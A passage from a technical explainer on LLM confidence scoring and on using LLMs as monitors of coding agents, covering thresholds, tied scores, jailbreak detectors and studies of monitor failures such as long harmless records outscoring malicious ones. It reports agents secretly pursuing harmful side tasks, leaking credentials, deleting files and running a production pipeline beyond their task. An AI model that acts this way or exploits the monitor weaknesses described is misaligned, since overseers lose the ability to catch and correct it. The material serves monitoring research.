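| Llama-3.1-8B, MNLI | 0.799 | 0.905 | 0.952 |
| GPT-4o-mini, BoolQ | 0.926 | 0.956 | 0.971 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, PubMedQA | 0.943 | 0.841 | 0.790 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, BoolQ | 0.976 | 0.772 | 0.961 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, PubMedQA | 0.953 | 0.667 | 0.960 |

Sun and colleagues conclude that combining answers helps weak models and can harm strong ones, but their published results support a narrower claim. In the nine combinations with accuracy below 85%, excluding GPT-5-nano's constant scores, the ten wordings raised the area by 0.020 on average, but all the gains came from three models on MNLI. The serious losses for strong models came mostly from the narrower questions, which lowered the area by 0.078 on average where accuracy was above 90%. The ten wordings made almost no difference in that range.

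The results for selective prediction are also mixed. The narrower questions gave a better risk-coverage curve than a single stated confidence in 10 combinations and a worse curve in 12.

The plain average over ten wordings did poorly because of conflicting polarity, and the narrower questions have the same problem. On MNLI, the positive class is "the second sentence does not follow from the first", but several of the questions ask for signs that it does follow. Averaging the questions' scores gave an area of 0.462, worse than a random ranking, while fitted weights gave 0.912.

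Fitted weights correct the direction of such questions. Suppose the marketplace asks whether a message mentions payment and whether it refers to the platform's own checkout. "Can I pay through the app?" might get 0.9 on both questions, while "Can I pay cash?" might get 0.9 and 0.1. Averaging gives 0.9 and 0.5, which ranks the innocent message about the app higher. With weights of 4 and −4 and b = 0, the app message scores 0.50 and the cash message scores 0.96, which is the right order.

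Reversing the misleading questions by hand only partly solves the problem. In one comparison on MNLI, it raised the area from 0.51 to 0.82, still below the 0.95 from a single stated confidence. The fitted weights also reduce the influence of uninformative questions, which reversal does not do.

Fitted weights can still lead to confident mistakes. Based on GPT-4o-mini's stated confidence, two MNLI cases had the same class probability of 0.85. Adding the answers to the narrower questions lowered the probabilities to 0.09 and 0.13. The first case was negative, but the second was positive, so the combined score replaced a correct prediction with a confident error. Because each weight belongs to a named question, staff can at least see which answers caused the error.

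The method requires labelled cases as well as ten calls per case. Sun and colleagues put the minimum at about 155 labelled cases for the narrower questions, including at least 40 for the temperature scaling. Pedapati and colleagues trained a regression on 1,000 questions, using features of a model's text outputs. They sampled five replies to each of several altered prompts, for example with sentences reordered or repeated, and measured how much the replies differed. On trivia, a regression trained on Llama's answers had an AUROC of 0.94 for GPT-4, compared with 0.96 for one trained on GPT-4's own answers. AUROC measures only ranking, and the probabilities may transfer less well, since the corrections of Ma and colleagues did poorly on other models.

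### Comparing messages with each other

The marketplace can show the model two messages and ask which is more likely to break the rule, instead of scoring each message alone. Many such comparisons produce a ranking, and the method needs only text output.

Yoon, Bulovic and Miller (2025), in *Using tournaments to calculate AUROC for zero-shot classification with LLMs*, computed the scores with the Elo system from chess. Every case starts with a rating near 1,000. Before a comparison, the expected chance that case A wins against case B is

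P = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) / 400)).

After a comparison, A's rating changes by 32 × (1 − P) if it wins and by −32 × P if it loses, where P is its predicted chance of winning. Two messages rated 1,000 each have a 50% chance of winning, so the winner moves to 1,016 and the loser to 984. If the winner then beats a message rated 1,100, which had a 62% chance of winning, the winner gains another 20 points.

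In each round, every case takes part in one comparison. AUROC levelled off after 10 to 20 rounds. With GPT-4o-mini, it reached 0.928 for judging whether sentences are grammatical and 0.883 for checking medical claims against abstracts. At the best threshold, F1 was 0.910 on the first task, compared with 0.895 for direct yes/no answers, and 0.753 on the second, compared with 0.701. These gains are probably overstated because the researchers used the test data to choose the best round and threshold. They also did not compare the ratings with stated confidence or token probabilities.

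Licht and colleagues made that comparison for their ratings of political texts. They fitted a Bradley-Terry model, which gives each text a strength z and sets the chance that text i wins against text j to

e^(zᵢ) / (e^(zᵢ) + e^(zⱼ)).

Unlike Elo, it uses all the results at once, so their order doesn't matter. The comparisons gave better scores than the ratings the models printed. But averaging the possible ratings, weighted by their token probabilities, worked as well or better and used only one text per prompt. For the negativity of campaign advertisements, Qwen-2.5-72B's weighted ratings had a rank correlation of 0.92 with the human ranking, against 0.87 for its comparisons. Pairwise comparison is therefore most useful when the provider doesn't return log-probabilities.

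Comparing every pair among the marketplace's 10,000 daily messages would take about 50 million calls, while a fifteen-round tournament would take 75,000. Yoon, Bulovic and Miller estimate that a round costs about as much as classifying every case once. The marketplace would pay roughly half that, because the two messages in each call share one copy of the long rule. At the earlier prices without caching, fifteen rounds would cost about $159 a day, compared with $20 for one direct answer per message. Licht and colleagues also presented each pair in both orders, because models can favour the first or second position, which doubles the cost.

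A message's rating is relative to the other messages in the tournament, so some message always comes first, even on a day without violations. To set a threshold for blocking, the marketplace would have to include labelled messages in every tournament and use Platt scaling to turn ratings into probabilities.

Comparing only messages that tie on a cheaper score could save money. If 600 messages share the top stated confidence and staff can read 200, fifteen rounds of pairwise comparisons among those 600 take 4,500 calls and cost about $10. Unlike random noise, the comparisons could put the likelier violations first, though neither study tested them on such ties.

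## Rare positives and few false alarms: scores for monitoring

Tied scores do the most harm when positives are rare, which is normal in monitoring. A monitor is a classifier that checks records of what people or AI systems have done and picks out the few that need attention. For example, companies that let AI agents write code can have an LLM check each agent's record (its messages, commands and their results) for leaked passwords or deleted files. According to IT Brief UK, OpenAI monitored tens of millions of its internal coding records and got about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity, or fewer than one per 10,000 records, and none at the highest level.

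### Five positives in 200 reviews

Suppose a software company has 100,000 records, of which 100 are positive, and its staff can review 200 records. The monitor outputs a verbalized score for each record. It gives its highest score to 80 of the positives and 2,997 of the 99,900 negatives.

These error rates look good, since the top value catches 80% of the positives and only 3% of the negatives. But 3,077 records share that value. If the staff pick 200 of them at random, they find on average

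200 × 80 / 3,077 ≈ 5.2 positives.

A test on balanced data would not reveal this problem. In the three datasets that Sun and colleagues used, 62% to 66% of the cases were positive. With 64% positives and the same error rates, 98% of the cases at the top value would be positive, compared with 2.6% of the company's records at that value. Correcting for the base rate would fix the probability attached to the top value, but the 3,077 records would still be tied.

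Those test sets also had only about 300 cases each, including just over 100 negatives. One false alarm was therefore about 1% of the negatives, a rate that would give the company 1,000 false alarms. Measuring performance at a false alarm rate of 0.1% takes thousands of negatives.

### Recall at a fixed false-alarm rate

Recall at a fixed false-alarm rate is a more useful metric for monitoring. It is the highest recall that any threshold can reach while flagging at most a given share of the negatives. The review budget determines which rate matters. With 200 reviews, the company can review at most 200 false alarms, or 0.2% of its negatives. The coarse score has a recall of zero at that rate, because even its highest threshold flags 3% of the negatives.

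This failure may not show up in AUROC. Suppose the company's other records all share a second, lower value. The table compares this coarse score with a fine score that ranks 60 positives and 140 negatives in the top 200 and orders the rest at random.

| Metric | Coarse score | Fine score |
|---|---|---|
| Positives found in 200 reviews | 5 | 60 |
| Recall at 0.2% false alarms | 0% | 60% |
| AUROC | 0.89 | 0.80 |
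| Partial AUROC, up to 20% false alarms | 0.75 | 0.64 |

The fine score finds twelve times as many positives but has the lower AUROC. This happens because AUROC gives equal weight to every false-alarm rate from 0 to 100%, and the company can use only rates up to 0.2%.

Partial AUROC, in the last row, counts only the area under the ROC curve up to a chosen false-alarm rate, divided by that rate. In *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents*, Storf, Barton-Cooper and colleagues (2026) used it with a limit of 20% to evaluate monitors that looked for agents secretly pursuing a harmful side task. With that limit, a perfect score gets 1 and a random one gets 0.1. The limit is a compromise, because metrics restricted to very low rates are noisy in small samples. But 20% would mean nearly 20,000 false alarms for the company, and in the example even the partial area is higher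 for the wrong score. The limit therefore has to be close to the false-alarm rate the operator can handle.

### Verdicts that can't be adjusted

A yes/no monitor has only one operating point, and its false-alarm rate may be far from the one the operator needs. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *AutoMonitor-Bench*, collected yes/no verdicts from 22 models on 3,010 items, half of which showed misbehaviour. Models that missed less misbehaviour generally raised more false alarms. Storf and colleagues asked for a suspicion score from 1 to 10 because they found it did significantly better than yes/no verdicts at low false-alarm rates.

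A verdict can also be useless when a score contains some information. In a post on the Alignment Forum, Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues had GPT-5.2 read part of another model's reasoning trace and predict whether the reasoning would end within the next 100 tokens. The right answer was yes in half the cases. When GPT-5.2 gave verdicts, it said yes in 97% of cases, or in all of them if the prompt included labelled examples. Its scores from 0 to 100 had an AUROC of 0.60 to 0.62, which is poor but better than chance.

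Across seven such tasks, scores from a prompt with examples did best among the LLM methods. Part of their advantage came from tuning a threshold on labelled cases, which can't be done with verdicts. But the tuning did not always transfer. With a threshold tuned on other kinds of questions, the score-based monitors also flagged 93% of cases in the first task. Simple classifiers trained on the words of the reasoning traces outperformed all the LLM monitors on average, so one is worth trying if an operator has enough labelled records.

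### Token scores at low false-alarm rates

Token probabilities are an obvious way to rank cases that tie for the highest score. Chegini and colleagues found that when the model did not reason first, token probabilities had much higher recall than stated confidence at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

An earlier study, *Toxicity Detection for Free* (Hu, Piet and colleagues, 2024), shows how much overall metrics can conceal. To detect toxic prompts, the researchers trained a logistic regression, called MULI, on the logits that the chatbot Llama 2 gave to every possible first token of its reply. Refusals often begin with words such as "Sorry", and these words tend to be more probable after a toxic prompt even when the chatbot does not refuse. The table compares MULI with Llama Guard on a test set of 4,721 benign and 362 toxic prompts.

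| Detector | Accuracy | Recall at 10% | Recall at 1% | Recall at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MULI | 97.7% | 98.3% | 81.2% | 42.5% |
| Llama Guard | 95.5% | 90.9% | 49.7% | 5.3% |

The two detectors differ by about 2 percentage points in accuracy but by a factor of eight in recall at a 0.1% false positive rate. Both use token logits, so the difference does not come from ties. MULI had the advantage of training on prompts from the same source as the test set. When Hu and colleagues trained it on one source and tested it on another, its area under the precision-recall curve was only slightly lower than that of a version trained on the second source (0.959 compared with 0.982). Its recall at the same false positive rate, however, was less than half as high (31% compared with 67%).

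Hu and colleagues also tested sampling, on 100 benign and 100 toxic prompts. They generated 100 replies to each prompt and used the share of refusals as the score. Its accuracy was 80.5%, but its recall at a 1% false alarm rate was zero, probably because Llama 2 refused some benign prompts in all 100 replies, which tied them with the most toxic ones. The logit of "I" as the first token, which often begins a refusal, had a recall of 31% at the same rate. With only 100 benign prompts, a 1% rate allows one false alarm, so these recall figures are rough.

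MULI needs the logits of the whole vocabulary, so in practice it requires an open model.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SelfGrader*, applied digit weighting to the detection of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. Their method asks the model to grade how malicious a prompt is from 0 to 100 and takes the weighted average of the possible grades. A second call grades how benign the prompt is in the same way. With equal weights, the score is

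s = ½ × malicious grade + ½ × (100 − benign grade).

With Llama-3-8B and a threshold of 50, the method let through 2.5% of the jailbreaks and blocked 1.9% of the benign prompts. Removing the second question raised the false-alarm rate to 29%, and removing the worked examples from the prompt let 70% of the jailbreaks through.

A longer scale also seemed to help. With two grades, 11.1% of the jailbreaks got through, compared with 2.5% with 101 grades and 2.2% with 1,000. But these results come from one threshold per scale, so some of the improvement may come from blocking more inputs overall rather than ranking them better.

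The fixed threshold also makes the method hard to judge for rare positives. At the same error rates, the company would flag about 97 of its 100 positives along with 1,900 negatives, and a random 200 of the flagged records would contain about ten positives. The score is fine-grained enough to rank the flagged records, so the top 200 might contain many more. Recall at 0.2% would show how many, but the paper does not report it.

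### Severity scores from 16 models

Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026) is the largest comparison of models as monitors of coding agents. Apollo, which studies AI safety and sells monitoring software, had 16 models use a detailed rubric to grade the severity of 2,904 agent records from 1 (no issue) to 10 (catastrophic harm).

An LLM made the records by inserting five kinds of failure into real coding sessions. These were exposed credentials, exposed personal data, unwanted deletions, ignored instructions and broader security problems. Each model was told which kind to look for, but not what the LLM had inserted or where.

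The study used Spearman's rank correlation and mean absolute error. Spearman's correlation measures how well a model's ranking of the records matches the reference ranking, which is what matters for a review queue. Mean absolute error measures how far the model's grades are from the reference grades on average, which matters if every grade above 8 triggers an alarm.

Claude Opus 4.8 had the best rank correlation, 0.90, at $0.42 per record. Claude Sonnet 5 without reasoning reached 0.89 at $0.19, and its grades were off by 0.96 points on average. GPT-5.5 had the smallest error of any single model, 0.90 points. Gemini 3 Flash was the best cheap model, at $0.04 per record. Reasoning raised the rank correlation of small models by 0.06 to 0.09 but hardly changed that of the strongest ones, perhaps because the prompt already required a detailed written justification.

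At these prices, grading the company's 100,000 records would cost $4,000 with Gemini 3 Flash and $42,000 with Opus 4.8. It would be cheaper to grade everything with Gemini and regrade only the top-scoring records with a stronger model than to use Opus for everything. Regrading 3,077 tied records with Opus would add about $1,300.

### A second model helps more than a second run

The models also differed in how severely they graded. Apollo chose the two records in the table to illustrate this. In the first, an agent ran a full production pipeline although its task was only to fix a bug and write tests. In the second, an agent saved a website token that is public by design. The last column shows the average of the three published grades.

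| Record | Reference | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.8 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Production pipeline | 8 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 6.0 |
| Public token | 2 | 1 | 7 | 3 | 3.7 |

GPT-5.5 gave both records a 7, so its score did not separate a serious failure from a trivial one. The average ranks them correctly, but a threshold of 7 would then miss the first record, so anyone who switches to an average has to choose a new threshold.

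Running GPT-5.5 repeatedly would probably not have helped. As with counting answers, repetition reduces only the noise between runs and leaves a model's bias unchanged. A second model has different biases, which can partly cancel the first model's. Apollo found that averaging different models beat repeating one model in almost all cases, most clearly on absolute error. The strongest models gained little from repetition because their grades varied little between runs. Storf and colleagues likewise found that repeated scores for the same record varied little compared with the uncertainty from the choice of records.

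The benefit of averaging depends on how similar the models' errors are. If two models' errors have the same variance and a correlation of r, averaging leaves (1 + r)/2 of that variance, or half if the errors are uncorrelated. The correlation was as high as 0.78 within the Claude family, which leaves 89%, and 0.76 between two GPT models. All of Apollo's best combinations therefore mixed providers.

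Combining the best models brought modest gains. Adding GPT-5.5 to Opus 4.8 raised the rank correlation from 0.90 to 0.91, and adding Gemini 3.1 Pro raised it to 0.92, at a total of $0.89 per record. The smallest error was 0.82 points for three models, compared with 0.90 for one. These gains are upper limits, because Apollo picked the best combinations using the same records it measured them on. Combining cheap models may be better value. Gemini 3 Flash with GPT-5.4 Nano costs $0.044, and Apollo reports that two cheap models often beat a single run of an expensive one.

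The study's main weakness is that LLMs also produced the reference grades. A pipeline of several models graded each record in multiple stages, with knowledge of the inserted failure. Apollo's researchers adjusted the pipeline until it matched their own judgement in 99 of 100 records they checked by hand. A model can still score well by sharing the pipeline's biases. Averaged scores may also have an advantage, since the reference itself combines several models' judgements. The records also don't test rare positives. Apollo chose how many failures of each severity to insert, and a rank correlation over all the records gives little information about the top 0.2%.

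Other evidence on combining models is less favourable. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that the median grade of three LLMs never beat the most accurate single judge in the main comparison, though choosing that judge on the same data favoured it. Combining models also can't correct errors that they share, and in 73 of the 84 cases where a specialized decision model was confidently wrong, the LLMs' median gave the same wrong answer.

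One possible shared error involves record length. In *Paranoid Monitors*, Yang, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) lengthened records from a simulated bank transfer task. Beyond 30,000 tokens, standard monitors gave harmless records higher suspicion scores than malicious ones. A company whose records vary in length should check whether long harmless ones fill the top of its queue.

### Prompts for ranking and prompts for thresholds

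Apollo Research's *What makes a good monitoring prompt?* (2026) then tested which parts of Apollo's prompt mattered. Three models graded 1,094 records with the full prompt of about 281 lines and with versions that each left out one part. The full prompt had an average error of 0.975 points and a rank correlation of 0.827.

| Part removed | Change in error | Change in rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
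| Written step-by-step reasoning | +0.254 | −0.073 |
| Severity rubric | +0.084 | +0.003 |
| Worked example | +0.045 | +0.007 |

Changes below about 0.04 in error or 0.05 in correlation could be due to chance. Only the written reasoning clearly affected the ranking. The rubric and the example mainly moved the grades up or down, so they matter more for a fixed threshold than for a review queue. The rubric's measured effect is partly circular because the reference grades follow the same rubric.

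The models' built-in reasoning made up for most of the loss when the prompt did not ask for written reasoning, but added nothing when the prompt did. These results concern written grades, so they don't contradict the finding that reasoning harms token scores at low false-alarm rates.

A company can also try several prompts and keep the best one. Storf and colleagues found that picking the best of 15 prompts usually worked about as well as much more elaborate optimization. With the open model Kimi K2.6, picking the best prompt raised partial AUROC by 0.19 over a basic prompt.

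### From severity to blocking

Apollo's commercial monitor makes yes/no decisions by applying thresholds to severity scores, although Apollo's comparison of models did not cover such decisions. According to Apollo Research's *Announcing Watcher Live*, fixed rules first approve or block about half of an agent's actions. A cheap model, GPT-5.6 Luna, then grades the rest for severity. Actions that score 6 or more, about 6% of all actions, go to Claude Opus 4.7 for a second grade, and the monitor blocks those that score at least 6 again.

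In a test on 1,965 actions from sessions with inserted failures, this caught 92.9% of the actions with a severity of 8 to 10 and blocked none with a severity of 1 to 3. These figures leave out severities 4 to 7, where decisions are hardest. Apollo also chose the models and thresholds using its own evaluations.

Blocking no harmless actions in a test of this size does not prove that false alarms are rare enough. Even if all 1,965 actions had been harmless, the actual false-alarm rate could be as high as 0.15% at 95% confidence, or 150 per 100,000 actions. Apollo's figure for everyday use is more informative. The monitor blocks fewer than 1 in 1,000 actions in that setting, so at most 100 in 100,000 could be false alarms, within a budget of 200 reviews.
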